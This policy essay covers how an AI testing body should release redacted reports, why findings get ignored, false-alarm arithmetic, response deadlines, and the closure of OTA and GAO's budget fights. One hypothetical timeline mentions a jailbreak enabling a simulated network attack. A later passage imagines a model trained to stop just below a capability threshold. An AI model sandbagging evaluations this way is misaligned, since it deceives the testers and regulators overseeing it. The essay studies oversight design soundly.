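The full restricted report would contain the methods and the flaws. The minister, the company and the committee would all receive it on the same day. The committee's copies should go to senior members of both the governing and opposition parties, since a majority may also prefer silence. The public report would be the same text with some passages removed, and the director could remove a passage only on one of these grounds:

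1. It would give practical help to an attacker.
2. It describes a flaw that the company has not yet fixed. This ground would lapse after the repair, or after 90 days.
3. It contains a trade secret of a kind listed in the access agreement.
4. It would reveal classified intelligence.

Each redaction would be marked with its length and the reason for it. Embarrassment and lost sales would not be valid reasons. American rules already forbid officials to classify information to prevent embarrassment, but the officials who apply those rules may themselves have something to hide.

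A minister who wanted a delay would have to sign a written objection stating the ground, the passages and an end date, at most two weeks away for the verdict and 30 days for the report. The committee would receive the objection, and the body would announce that the objection existed. British law could require the committee's consent for a second delay, but US law could not, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress can override executive decisions only by passing a law. An American official could therefore keep issuing new objections, but would have to sign each one.

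The dates below follow one imagined evaluation of a new model in 2027.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 5 April | Testers get working access. The director sets 14 May for the verdict and 25 June for the public report. |
| 16 April | Testers find a jailbreak that lets the model complete a simulated attack on a company network. The director sends an urgent notice to the company and the minister. |
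| 23 April | The director sends the notice to the committee, with the minister's comments if there are any. |
| 30 April | Testing ends after 20 working days. |
| 7 May | The company and the minister receive drafts of the verdict and the full report. |
| 13 May | The minister objects to releasing the verdict because the company has not fixed the flaw. The objection expires on 28 May. |
| 14 May | The body announces the delay, its ground and its end date. |
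| 26 May | Testers confirm that the company's repair works. |
| 28 May | The verdict comes out. It shows that the model crossed the cyberattack threshold before the repair and not after it. |
| 4 June | Comments on the full report close. The company asks for three cuts. |
| 11 June | The minister, the company and the committee receive the final restricted report. |
| 25 June | The public report comes out with two marked gaps. |
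| 23 September | The director reviews the gaps. |

The company first asked the director to cut the wording of the jailbreak. Its own model was safe by then, but the same wording might work on a rival's, so the director agreed under the first ground. The company also asked to remove a detail of the model's training, which the access agreement listed as a trade secret. Its third request was to remove the score on the simulated attack because publishing it would hurt sales. The director refused because harm to sales is not one of the four grounds for removal.

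Suppose the company had planned to launch the model on 17 May. The body could not stop the launch, but customers would have known since 14 May that the model had a flaw serious enough for a minister to delay the verdict. The drawback of announcing the delay is that attackers would also have known the flaw existed, though not how to exploit it.

A minister might instead want to hide the result because the company had promised to build a data centre in the country. The minister would then have to give a false reason in writing, and committee members from both sides could compare it with the full report.

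## Why sound findings are ignored, and how to make them count

Publishing a finding lets outsiders read it but does not make anyone act on it. Officials who have no wish to hide a finding may still ignore it because they have already made the decision, assume a colleague is dealing with the problem, or remember that the last warning came to nothing. Legislators who notice this usually propose a legal duty to reply, which helps with some of these causes but does little about others.

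### How a finding gets lost

OTA's critics thought its reports were too slow, but even a prompt report can come too late if officials decide early. Once a minister has announced a policy, evaluators with a contrary finding have to persuade the minister to reverse the policy in public, which is much harder than influencing an open decision.

Findings are sometimes ignored because nobody has the job of acting on them. In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix, Arizona, warned in a memo that followers of Osama bin Laden might be training at American flight schools, and proposed a nationwide check. He addressed it to several people at headquarters and in New York. The managers of the two headquarters units concerned did not see it until after the 11 September attacks, and no single person had to explain why the check had not been made.

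Acting on a finding often causes trouble for the person who receives it. A manager who delays a launch on testers' advice immediately misses a deadline and annoys superiors, while the testers face neither consequence. If the delay prevents a disaster, the manager gets no credit, because nobody will know the launch would have gone wrong.

Cautious wording lets readers choose their own interpretation. In 1951 Sherman Kent's office estimated that there was a "serious possibility" of a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year. When a State Department official asked what the phrase meant, Kent put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official had assumed they were much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. A report that an AI model "could assist" an attacker is ambiguous in the same way, and the testers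 usually have figures they could give instead.

### False alarms

In the spring of 1973 Israel's chief of staff, David Elazar, put his forces on alert and called up some reservists because Egypt seemed to be preparing an attack. The head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, thought war unlikely, and no attack came. When Egyptian troops massed again that autumn, Zeira again thought war unlikely, and colleagues had more reason to believe him because he had been right in the spring. Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October, before Israel had mobilised its reserves.

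When real dangers are rare, even a competent body with a good test will raise mostly false alarms. Suppose it tests 1,000 AI models, of which 10 are dangerous. The test catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 5% of the 990 safe ones, or about 50. The minister receives 59 alarms, of which 9, or about 15%, are real. The chance that the first five are all false is a little over 40%, and a minister who has needlessly delayed five products may not read the sixth report closely.

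The figures below show how this changes when flagged models get a second test and when the number of dangerous models varies. Each second test catches 90% of the dangerous models it examines.

| Situation | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 9 | 50 | 15% | 1 |
| A second test whose errors are unrelated to the first's | 8.1 | 2.5 | 76% | 1.9 |
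| A second test that repeats half of the first's false alarms | 8.1 | 25 | 24% | 1.9 |
| One test, but 100 of the 1,000 models are dangerous | 90 | 45 | 67% | 10 |

A second test helps greatly if a different team uses a different method, but much less if both teams share the same mistaken assumption. The second test also misses some dangerous models that the first one caught. The last row shows that alarms become more reliable as dangerous models become more common, even if the test does not improve. Officials who learned to discount alarms in the early years would then be wrong to keep discounting them.

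An alarm that is probably false can still be worth acting on if acting costs little compared with the harm it could prevent. With a 15% chance that the danger is real, a delay is worthwhile if it could prevent harm more than about 6.6 times its cost. A two-week delay that costs a company $20 million is therefore worthwhile if releasing a dangerous model would do more than about $131 million of damage. Cutting off every user, as Anthropic did with Mythos and Fable in June 2026, would require a higher probability of danger or much greater potential harm.

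In practice, testers don't know how many models are dangerous or how often their own tests are wrong, so they should keep a public count of the alarms they raise and how many a second test confirms. Counting an alarm as correct only if harm followed would be misleading, because a true warning looks false when the company fixes the flaw in time.

### Betts on why failures are inevitable

Governments often reorganise their intelligence agencies after a surprise attack. In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the American political scientist Richard Betts argued that such reforms cannot prevent the next failure, because the evidence before an attack is ambiguous, analysts' judgments are uncertain, and reforms decay once the memory of the failure fades. Betts blamed the worst failures mainly on the psychology of leaders. Analysts had often found the relevant facts, but leaders interpreted them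 to fit what they already believed.

The remedies also have drawbacks. If analysts warn at every sign of danger, they raise more false alarms and leaders stop listening, but if they wait for certainty, they warn too late. An agency can appoint somebody to argue against the prevailing view, but colleagues soon discount objections that they know are part of the job. Betts still expected reform to bring small improvements, so his argument doesn't justify doing nothing.

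Ambiguous evidence is less of a problem in AI testing, where a second team can repeat a test. Leaders' preconceptions are just as much of a problem, because a more accurate test does not help if the minister has already decided what the result means.

### The State Department's dissent on Iraq

In September 2002 senators asked the American intelligence agencies for a joint estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. The agencies finished it in about three weeks, on 1 October. Most of them judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. An important part of their evidence was Iraq's attempt to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which they thought were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

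The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR), a much smaller office than the CIA, disagreed. It considered the evidence inadequate and accepted the Energy Department experts' view that the tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges. It also called reports that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa "highly dubious". After the invasion, American investigators concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had not restarted it.

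INR's dissent failed for several of the reasons above. Vice President Dick Cheney had said in August that there was "no doubt" Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and Congress voted to authorise war ten days after the agencies finished the estimate. The public version, released on 4 October, attributed the nuclear judgment to "most analysts" without naming INR or explaining its reasons. The doubts about African uranium were in an annex, and a White House official later told reporters that the President had not read the footnotes of a 90-page document.

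The dissent was also easy to discount. INR agreed that Saddam Hussein wanted nuclear weapons and was making at least a limited effort to get them. It did not dissent from the majority's judgments on chemical and biological weapons, which also proved wrong. The Energy Department doubted that the tubes were meant for the nuclear programme but still agreed with the majority about the programme as a whole. A careful reader in October 2002 could reasonably have trusted most of the agencies over one small bureau.

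By March 2003 that excuse was weaker. United Nations inspectors had returned to Iraq, and their head, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported on 7 March that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The invasion began less than two weeks later. This supports Betts, because better evidence arrived in time but did not change the decision.

INR had more success with its own boss, Secretary of State Colin Powell. When he was preparing his February 2003 speech to the UN Security Council, the bureau marked 38 claims in a draft as weak or unsupported, and the drafters removed or changed 28 of them. Powell had a strong reason to care, since he would be making the claims in his own name. But he kept the claim about the tubes, while acknowledging that experts disagreed about them.

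### The loss of Columbia

On 16 January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the shuttle's left wing. Engineers wanted pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers refused to request them. On 1 February hot gas entered the damaged wing during re-entry and the shuttle broke up, killing its crew of seven.

According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the shuttle programme's leaders decided that the foam strike was only a maintenance problem long before any analysis began. Foam had hit shuttles for 22 years without destroying one, and managers took this as evidence of safety. The engineers assessing the damage had the right expertise, but they had a vague remit and little direct contact with the mission's managers. Managers spent at least as much time checking whether the engineers had followed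 the proper procedure as asking why they wanted a picture of the shuttle.

Managers also believed, without studying the question, that nothing could be done about a damaged wing, and people have little reason to pay for a finding they expect to be useless. NASA later found, at the board's request, that a rescue by the shuttle Atlantis would have been risky but feasible.

NASA had safety staff whose job was to challenge such decisions, but the shuttle programme paid for them. Programmes "bought" safety services from NASA's centres, so a programme's budget affected how much checking it received. One official advised the shuttle programme on safety, represented both the Johnson Space Center and NASA headquarters, and had to independently assess his own activities. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the safety staff were largely silent during the flight.

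NASA had been warned before that its safety staff lacked independence. The commission on the 1986 Challenger disaster recommended an independent safety office. NASA created one, but its head lacked direct authority over safety work, and safety staff still depended on other programmes for money. In 1990 GAO recommended central funding, but NASA did not adopt it. In 2002 a task force reported that NASA still had no truly independent safety function able to stop a mission.

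The board recommended a technical authority, funded by NASA headquarters, that would own the shuttle's technical requirements and decide on any exceptions. The aviation journalist Graham Warwick quoted board member Stephen Turcotte as saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." Spaceflight Now reported that the authority would also verify that a shuttle was ready to launch and decide what counted as an anomaly, and would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

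#### Would a separate authority have helped?

The board disagreed with Betts about how much organisation matters. It considered NASA's structure and culture as much a cause of the accident as the foam. It pointed to the US Navy's reactor programme, whose director serves at least eight years and which keeps technical and funding authority away from programme managers. The Navy had accumulated more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The board also cited the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that independently checks Air Force rockets before launch. Those rockets failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches.

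These comparisons are suggestive but not controlled. Commercial launches may have involved newer rockets or less experienced teams, and the Navy's programme differs from NASA in many ways besides its structure. The shuttle's record after 2003 is also weak evidence. NASA flew it 22 more times without losing a crew, but the shuttle had also flown 87 times without a loss between the Challenger and Columbia disasters, under the arrangements the board condemned.

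The Columbia Accident Investigation Board shared Betts's worry that reforms decay. It predicted that NASA's vigilance would fade over time, and wanted NASA to report to Congress each year, during the budget review, on what it had done. But the board admitted that it did not know how anyone would follow up on its recommendations about management and culture, and it left enforcement to the White House and Congress.

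### Tracking recommendations

The mildest way to follow up is to keep a public list of what an agency has and has not done. GAO publishes the status of each recommendation until the agency acts or GAO closes it for another reason. According to GAO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan*, agencies had implemented 77% of its past recommendations in the 2025 measure, compared with 70% in 2024, 75% in 2023 and 77% in 2022. The target is 80%. In 2025 GAO began measuring the rate five years after it made the recommendations, so the 2025 figure is not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

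A rate of 77% is impressive for a body that cannot force anyone to act, but it probably overstates GAO's influence. Agencies would have made some of the changes anyway, and GAO itself judges whether they have complied. The figure also gives a minor paperwork change the same weight as a major reform. A body with an 80% target has some reason to recommend changes that agencies will accept.

Rates also vary by subject. GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report 2025* gives rates of about 84% for cybersecurity recommendations since 2010 and 88% for recommendations to the Department of Veterans Affairs, but only a little over half for COVID-19 pandemic recommendations. A pandemic recommendation often requires several agencies to prepare for an event that may not recur for years, so each agency can leave the work to the others.

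Since 2015 GAO has also written to the heads of agencies about the recommendations it considers most important. NASA received such a letter in August 2025. By July 2026 it had acted on none of its priority recommendations, which concerned the costs of the Artemis moon programme, cybersecurity risks and contracting, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Cites NASA Inaction on 2025 Priority Recommendations* (2026). NASA had nevertheless implemented 72% of GAO's recommendations by the five-year measure, so an agency's overall rate can look healthy even when it has not acted on the most important recommendations.

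Congress also ignores some of GAO's advice. GAO reports that 277 of the more than 1,150 matters it has asked Congress to consider since 2000 were still open in April 2026. Brown (2026) estimated in *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* that acting on all open recommendations to Congress and agencies could bring financial benefits of $132 billion to $251 billion.

A five-year measure is far too slow for AI because companies replace their models within months. A testing body should track its findings in weeks and record who received each one, what they did about it and whether a re-test showed an improvement.

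### Deadlines for a reply

A duty to respond requires whoever receives a finding to accept it, or give reasons for rejecting it, by a deadline. American law imposes this duty on the Transportation Secretary, who must reply in writing within 90 days to recommendations from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The reply must say whether the department will adopt the recommendation in full, in part or not at all, and give a timetable or the reasons for refusing. The board also asks manufacturers, railways and state governments to reply to its recommendations, but the law doesn't require them to.

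Britain relies mainly on convention. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee examines government spending, usually on the basis of a National Audit Office report. The government normally replies within about two months in a Treasury Minute, which accepts or rejects each recommendation and gives a target date for those it accepts. It later publishes progress reports. Each department also has an accounting officer, usually its most senior civil servant, who answers personally to the committee for the department's spending, which addresses the problem that nobody has the job of acting on findings.

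| Whose finding | Who must reply | Deadline | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB | The Transportation Secretary | 90 days | Statute |
| GAO | The head of the agency | 180 days | Statute |
| Public Accounts Committee | The government, through the Treasury | About two months | Convention |
| AISI or the US centre | Nobody | None | None |

The same two-month convention covers other Commons committees, so ministers should answer the business committee's November report on AI by about 18 January 2027.

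The NTSB has long reported that recipients act acceptably on roughly four in five of its recommendations, similar to GAO's rate. As with GAO, nobody can tell how many they would have adopted without the duty to reply, and no experiment has compared recommendations that required a reply with ones that didn't. The duty does make refusals public, which gives journalists and legislators something specific to ask about.

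Some sound recommendations still go unadopted for decades, until a disaster prompts action. After a crash in Darien, Connecticut, in 1969, the NTSB first recommended automatic systems to stop trains from colliding. Railways objected to the cost, and regulators did not require the systems. In September 2008, a commuter train in Chatsworth, California, hit a freight train and killed 25 people. Within weeks, Congress passed a law requiring the technology. Railways finished installing it in 2020, after Congress had extended the deadline.

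A 90-day deadline for replying to findings about an AI model would often expire after the launch. A better rule would require a minister to answer the testers before a department buys the model or a regulator clears it. Most findings do not need a minister's reply, and if every minor flaw required one, officials would soon write standard replies to all of them.

### Thresholds agreed in advance

A threshold specifies in advance which result will trigger which action. This can overcome several of the obstacles at once, because officials decide before they have a particular product to protect, a number leaves less room for interpretation, and the rule can name the person who must act.

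The US Congress has set thresholds for growth in weapons costs since the early 1980s, under a law known as Nunn-McCurdy. If a weapon's unit cost rises 15% above its current baseline, the Pentagon must notify Congress. At 25%, the Secretary of Defense must cancel the programme unless he certifies, among other things, that it is essential and that no cheaper alternative would do. Separate thresholds apply to growth since the original baseline.

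In January 2024 the Air Force reported that its new Sentinel nuclear missile had passed the higher limit for cost growth. A review then put the increase at 81%. In July the Pentagon certified the missile and continued the programme, but withdrew approval for one development stage and ordered a restructuring. The law has seldom led to a cancellation, but it does force a senior official to review the programme and sign a justification.

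A threshold for AI could work as follows, though the numbers are only illustrative. Testers run a model, with its safeguards on, through the 32-step simulated network attack that AISI and the US centre used to test Kimi K3. If the model completes more than 20 steps on average, its release pauses for 14 days while a second team tests it with a different method. If that team confirms the result, a named minister has seven days to allow or forbid the release and publish the reasons. This would need a regulator, separate from the testers, with the power to pause a release.

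The rule also has to say what happens if the minister does nothing. Josh Gottheimer's bill would let the developer go ahead, so a distracted or reluctant official could approve a dangerous model by ignoring it. If the pause continued instead, the same official could block a harmless product indefinitely. It would be safer to continue the pause until the minister decides but let the company go to court after a month or two, because the company has a strong reason to demand an answer and the public may not know that a decision is pending.

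Thresholds can be gamed. Auditors in Gujarat reported many pollution readings just below the legal limit, and an AI company could similarly train a model to stop at step 19 if the threshold were step 20. A fixed test also misses dangers that nobody thought to include, and it becomes outdated as models improve. The testing body should therefore be able to revise thresholds every year, but not while it is testing a model that the change would affect.

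Officials can also waive a threshold. The space shuttle's design rules did not allow foam to break off and hit the orbiter, but this happened on flight after flight, and the programme kept accepting it. The Columbia board therefore wanted somebody outside the programme to control exceptions.

### What a duty to respond cannot do

A government can reply to a recommendation on time without acting on it. After a fire at Lakanal House, a London tower block, killed six people in 2009, the coroner recommended in 2013 that the government review its guidance on fire safety in buildings. Coroners' rules gave ministers 56 days to answer. The responsible minister, Eric Pickles, replied in time and said he expected new guidance in 2016-17. The government still had not published it in June 2017, when fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower and killed 72 people. The reply met the legal duty in full,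 and no rule required anyone to check what happened next.

Agencies can also fix a fault without replying to the person who reported it. Between September 2025 and February 2026, GAO auditors posing as members of the public told 23 agencies about faults that made their websites and other technology hard for disabled people to use. By May, 19 agencies had not answered, according to FedScoop's *Agencies left website accessibility problems unfixed after GAO flagged them* (2026). But 14 had fixed the fault, so at least ten must have done so without replying. A committee that counted replies would have misjudged those agencies, so re-testing is a better measure.

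A duty to respond to findings does not supply the money or staff to fix the problems. The housing department, which did not fix its fault, had lost accessibility staff in 2025 and had paused its plans for improvement. Congress has given the Pentagon a firm deadline to pass a financial audit in the fiscal year that begins in October 2027, but it failed for the ninth year running in 2026, according to Arab News' *Pentagon fails ninth straight audit despite progress in organizing finances* (2026). Of its 25 separately audited units, 14 passed, up from 11 the year before, but it still uses about 149 financial systems, some with 50-year-old code.

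The duty also does not help if officials keep the testers from making a finding at all. GAO spent 18 months examining the access that six teams from DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting operation, had to agencies' computer systems. FedScoop's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* reports that the Small Business Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs did not respond to GAO's requests for information. NOAA, the weather and oceans agency, argued that GAO lacked authority to audit at the request of a committee's senior minority member. GAO insisted that it had a legal right to the information but could not establish how much access the teams had.

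An official's reply can be complete and prompt but still wrong. A court can usually order the official to answer but not to agree, and a legislature controlled by the official's own party may not press for a better answer. A duty to respond therefore cannot overcome a leader's settled belief, which Betts thought was the main cause of failure, but it can at least show who made the decision and on what grounds.

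In June 2006, as NASA prepared to launch the shuttle Discovery, its chief engineer and its head of safety declined to endorse the launch because foam might again break off the fuel tank. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, overruled them and explained publicly that the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery flew safely in July, which does not prove Griffin right because even risky launches usually succeed. But he had heard the objection before the launch and accepted responsibility for rejecting it.

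## Building political support that outlasts one government

Legislators create fixed terms, levies and duties to reply, and they can also repeal them. A testing body therefore needs supporters who will defend it after its founders leave office, but the law limits what it can do to recruit them.

### What a public body may do to defend itself

Since 1919, federal law has forbidden American officials to spend appropriated money on influencing Congress without its express authorisation. Officials may still answer members' questions and ask for laws or money through official channels. The Justice Department interprets the ban as aimed mainly at large campaigns that urge the public to contact Congress, and it appears never to have prosecuted anyone for breaking it. Yearly spending laws also ban "publicity or propaganda", and GAO issues legal opinions on whether agencies have complied.

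In 2015 GAO found that the Environmental Protection Agency had broken the spending rules while promoting a new water pollution regulation. The agency had arranged for supporters to post an identical message on social media, and people who saw it could not tell that the agency had written it. The agency had also linked to campaign groups' web pages urging readers to lobby Congress.

Executive agencies must also support the President's budget in public. The White House budget office tells witnesses to answer Congress's questions frankly but not to volunteer opinions that conflict with the President's programme. A director of the US centre who thought the President had requested too little could say so only if a member of Congress asked. At the July 2026 hearing, Jay Obernolte asked whether the centre had enough money, and Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, replied that it "can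 certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop. GAO has more freedom because it belongs to Congress. It writes its own budget request, which the President must send to Congress unchanged.

British civil servants speak for ministers, so AISI's staff cannot campaign against a budget that their minister has accepted.

Rules against agencies using public money to campaign for more of it are reasonable, since such campaigns would give them an unfair advantage over everyone else who wants that money. Campaigning could also damage a testing body's reputation for impartiality. But the rules leave the campaigning to outsiders, who have their own aims and may lose interest.

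### The closure of the Office of Technology Assessment

Congress designed the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) so that neither party would control it. Six senators and six representatives sat on its board, with equal numbers from each party, and the chair alternated between the two chambers. OTA's reports set out the options on a subject without recommending one. By 1995 it had a budget of $21.97 million and 190 employees, according to *On the Edge* (AIP, 1995), a bulletin from the American Institute of Physics. It published nearly 750 assessments, background papers and other documents in total, according to *In Memoriam* (Houghton, 1995), a tribute by a New York Republican who had served on its board.

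Both parties had equal numbers on OTA's board, but they did not have an equal stake in its work. OTA could begin a study only at the request of a committee chair or the board, or on its director's initiative after consulting the board. A chair could make a request on behalf of the committee's senior minority member but did not have to. Democrats controlled the House from 1955 to 1995, so no Republican chaired a House committee in those years, and by 1995 most House Republicans had never been in a position to order an OTA report.

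#### The charge of bias

The most damaging accusation concerned the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. In 1984 OTA published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter, who later became Secretary of Defense. Carter concluded that a perfect or near-perfect defence was too unlikely to base national policy on. Experts from the missile defence programme and the Los Alamos weapons laboratory questioned the paper's accuracy. OTA's director, Jack Gibbons, asked three outside analysts to review it, and they advised against withdrawing it.

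The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, objected that the three reviewers were unsympathetic to missile defence. It accused at least one OTA division of putting the political aim of discrediting the plan ahead of balanced analysis. The Congressional Research Service's history of OTA notes that the same Heritage paper praised the office's quality control, calling it about as careful as GAO's. Four years later Senator Jesse Helms, a Republican, called OTA's work on the subject "pernicious".

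Carter's main conclusion has held up well, since the United States never built a shield like the one Reagan described. But that did not repair relations with the people whose project the paper had criticised. Physics Today's *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die* (2020) reports that at a House hearing in December 2019, Republican Bill Posey was still citing the 1984 Heritage paper, which had also accused OTA of leaking sensitive information.

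A body can survive an unpopular finding if the finding's opponents also depend on the body's other work. OTA could perhaps have reduced the damage by choosing at least one reviewer whom supporters of missile defence trusted. That reviewer might have disagreed with Carter, but the supporters would have found it harder to present a published disagreement about physics as a plot.

#### Slowness and duplication

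Robert Walker, the Republican who chaired the House Science Committee in 1995, thought OTA did decent long-term studies but took too long. A thorough assessment could take 18 months or more, because OTA gathered outside experts and sent drafts to reviewers. But it also gave briefings and testimony during its studies, so members who followed them did not have to wait for the final report.

The charge of duplication predated the Republican majority. In 1979 Senator Jim Sasser, a Democrat who chaired the subcommittee that funded OTA, said colleagues kept asking him whether the office repeated the work of GAO, the Congressional Research Service and others. He told OTA's leaders that these questions made him doubt the office was needed. OTA therefore had 16 years to explain to the legislators who controlled its budget how its role differed.

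Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, made a good case in 2006 that other sources of advice differed from the agency's in ways that mattered to Congress. For example, the National Academies, which advise the government on science, usually bring experts together to agree on a recommendation, while members of Congress often want a list of options and the case for each. But this subtle argument is hard to make to someone looking for an agency to cut.

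#### The votes of 1995

Republicans won both chambers in the 1994 election and promised to shrink the government. Their leaders wanted to cut $200 million from Congress's own $2.4 billion budget, and OTA accounted for almost $22 million. OTA had "no large, protective constituency, so it's an easy kill", according to a Congressional Quarterly article quoted in the AIP bulletin. The House also failed to appoint its members to OTA's board that year, so only the senators remained on it while Congress decided whether to close the office.

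Ron Packard, a California Republican, managed the bill that would end OTA's funding. He told the House that OTA had done a good job but that other agencies could do the same work. Vic Fazio, the senior Democrat on Packard's subcommittee, proposed restoring the office. He pointed out that the bill was already $26 million below its spending limit, more than OTA's whole budget, so Congress could stay within the limit without closing OTA.

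Amo Houghton, the Republican who later wrote the tribute, proposed a compromise that would cut OTA's budget to $15 million and move it into the Library of Congress. AIP's *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995) describes the votes that followed. On 21 June the House adopted Houghton's version by 228 votes to 201, then rejected the amended proposal by 214 to 213. Democrats protested that the Republican leadership had ignored two Democrats who were trying to vote. The leadership agreed to cancel the result, and the next day the House approved the $15 million by 220 to 204.

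According to the Congressional Research Service's history, the House did not pass the transfer. But the Congressional Record (1995), the official account of the debate, lists 220 members who voted for it, a majority. They include Earl Hilliard and Thomas Foglietta, the two Democrats who, as Fazio mentioned in the debate, had complained about the earlier vote. The history's error may come from the cancelled vote, or from the final law, which left the transfer out.

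Houghton's compromise to save one small office would have taken the money from the Library, which gave members who liked the Library a reason to vote against it. Packard warned that the Library would lose a quarter of the cataloguing for its new holdings. He also said that the Speaker strongly opposed the amendment. Other rescue plans should avoid taking money from an institution that members like.

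The Senate voted against OTA by 54 to 45 on 20 July, although two senior Republicans, Orrin Hatch and Ted Stevens, had joined the attempt to save it. A committee from both chambers then had to settle the difference with the House, where a majority had supported OTA. AIP's *Senate Votes to Terminate OTA; Action Shifts to Conference Committee* (1995) reported that all but one of the Republicans likely to sit on that committee had voted against the office. On 27 July the committee, which included hardly any of OTA's Republican supporters, agreed to close it.

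OTA closed on 29 September 1995. Houghton reported that its staff kept working to the end, and that after the closure more than 30 reports would still go to the committees that had requested them.

### How the work returned inside GAO

Because the statute is still in force, Congress could reopen OTA by funding it and appointing a board, but repeated attempts have failed. In 2004 the House voted 252 to 115 against a plan by Rush Holt, a physicist and New Jersey Democrat, to rebuild some of OTA's abilities. It rejected revivals of the office by 236 to 191 in 2017 and by 217 to 195 in 2018, largely along party lines, according to Nextgov's *Congress Says It Doesn’t Need a Tech Advisory Office* (2018). The 2018 proposal would have cost $2.5 million. In 2019, with Democrats in control, the House approved $6 million, but the final law included no money for OTA.

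Congress rebuilt part of the work of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) inside the Government Accountability Office (GAO). In 2001 it told GAO to spend up to $500,000 on a trial, and in November 2002, seven years after OTA closed, GAO published an assessment of fingerprint scanners and similar technology for border control. GAO produced only 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019. OTA published up to 55 documents a year in its busiest years, though many were much shorter than a full assessment. In 2019 GAO created a dedicated science and technology office and planned to increase its analysts from 49 to 140.

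Housing technology assessment in GAO has advantages, because GAO is large and members of both parties already use it. But Michael McCord, who served on a panel that reviewed Congress's science advice, noted that GAO's design suits it to looking back at what agencies have done, while OTA tried to anticipate what was coming. In 2019 the panel reported that opinions differed on whether GAO's assessments were as good as OTA's.

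GAO's progress also became a reason not to bring OTA back. The panel did not evaluate that option because Congress had already spent years building up GAO. Congress then added $40 million to GAO's budget, some of it for science staff, and gave OTA nothing. Supporters of a closed body can therefore expect even a partial replacement to make its return less likely.

### The fights over GAO's budget

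Because technology assessment is done inside GAO, an attack on GAO now threatens that work too. In June 2025 a House subcommittee approved a bill that would give GAO $415.4 million for fiscal 2026, about half of its existing $812 million. The vote was 6 to 4 along party lines, according to Roll Call's *House subcommittee advances Legislative Branch spending bill*. Democrats called the cut retribution for GAO's finding that President Trump was illegally withholding money Congress had appropriated. David Valadao, the subcommittee's Republican chair, said Congress should lead by example in reducing spending.

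Two details support the Democrats' reading. The bill would have cut the budgets it covered by 5% overall, so GAO's cut was far out of proportion. The House bill would also have barred GAO from suing the administration over withheld money without Congress's approval. GAO can bring such suits under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, and restricting them would save almost nothing.

The final 2026 law gave GAO $812 million and left out the limit on lawsuits. House Republicans tried again for 2027 with a bill that would provide $612 million and restore the limit. House Appropriations Committee Democrats estimated that the bill would force GAO to lay off more than 1,000 employees.

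The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a campaign group, could make arguments for GAO that GAO would find awkward to make itself. In a letter to the appropriations committees, POGO (2026) called GAO a trusted partner of both parties and urged the committees to reject the cut. It also noted that GAO had sued under the 1974 act only once, against President Ford's administration over housing money. That record makes the power to sue look harmless, but an opponent could also use it to argue that GAO doesn't need the power. The threat of a lawsuit probably matters more now than the record suggests. In September 2026 GAO found that Trump could not lawfully let more than $800 million expire by withholding it until the end of the fiscal year (Boston 25 News, *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending*).

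On 12 November Senate Republicans published a draft bill that would give GAO $860 million, nearly 6% more than in 2026 and the full amount GAO requested. The draft contains no limit on lawsuits, according to *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts* (Heller, 2026). The House and Senate have not agreed on a figure. Steptoe described the wider spending talks as deadlocked on 20 November, and the stopgap law keeps GAO at its 2026 level for now.

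GAO has so far done better than OTA partly because its opponents control only one chamber of Congress. In 1995 Republican leaders in both chambers wanted to abolish OTA. In 2025 and 2026 the House proposed deep cuts to GAO, but Senate Republicans did not go along. When the chambers disagree, a stopgap law usually continues last year's funding, which helps GAO because it already has $812 million.

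GAO's size and range of customers also help. It answers requests from committee leaders of both parties and publishes an annual estimate of the money its work has saved. OTA did not recommend particular policies, so it had a harder time claiming credit for savings. Even so, the 1995 Congress cut GAO's budget by about a quarter over two years.

#### The nomination of Eric Ueland

Opponents who cannot cut a body's budget may try to choose its head. Trump has nominated Eric Ueland, a deputy director of the White House budget office, to fill the vacant post of head of GAO, which has a 15-year term. The budget office is the main target of GAO's findings about withheld money, and its director, Russell Vought, has said GAO should not exist. At the hearing on 19 November, Ueland promised not to be a "lackey" and supported GAO's existence. He also said he had not read GAO's reports on the withheld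 money because he did not want to prejudge them, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump's Pick to Lead Government Spending Watchdog Won't Say Whether His Administration* (2026).

The dispute is as much about procedure as about Ueland. By law, a commission of ten congressional leaders from both parties should send the President at least three names. Gary Peters, the Senate committee's senior Democrat, said the commission had never met to discuss candidates. Two former heads of GAO wrote that Rand Paul, the committee's Republican chair, had asked for names to come to him instead. FedScoop's *Ueland says he wouldn’t be a White House ‘lackey’* reports that James Lankford, another Republican, thought the White House had followed the letter of the law but was not sure it had followed the whole spirit. By comparison, Gene Dodaro, GAO's last permanent head, went through a year-long search with 13 interviews,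 and the Senate confirmed him without opposition.

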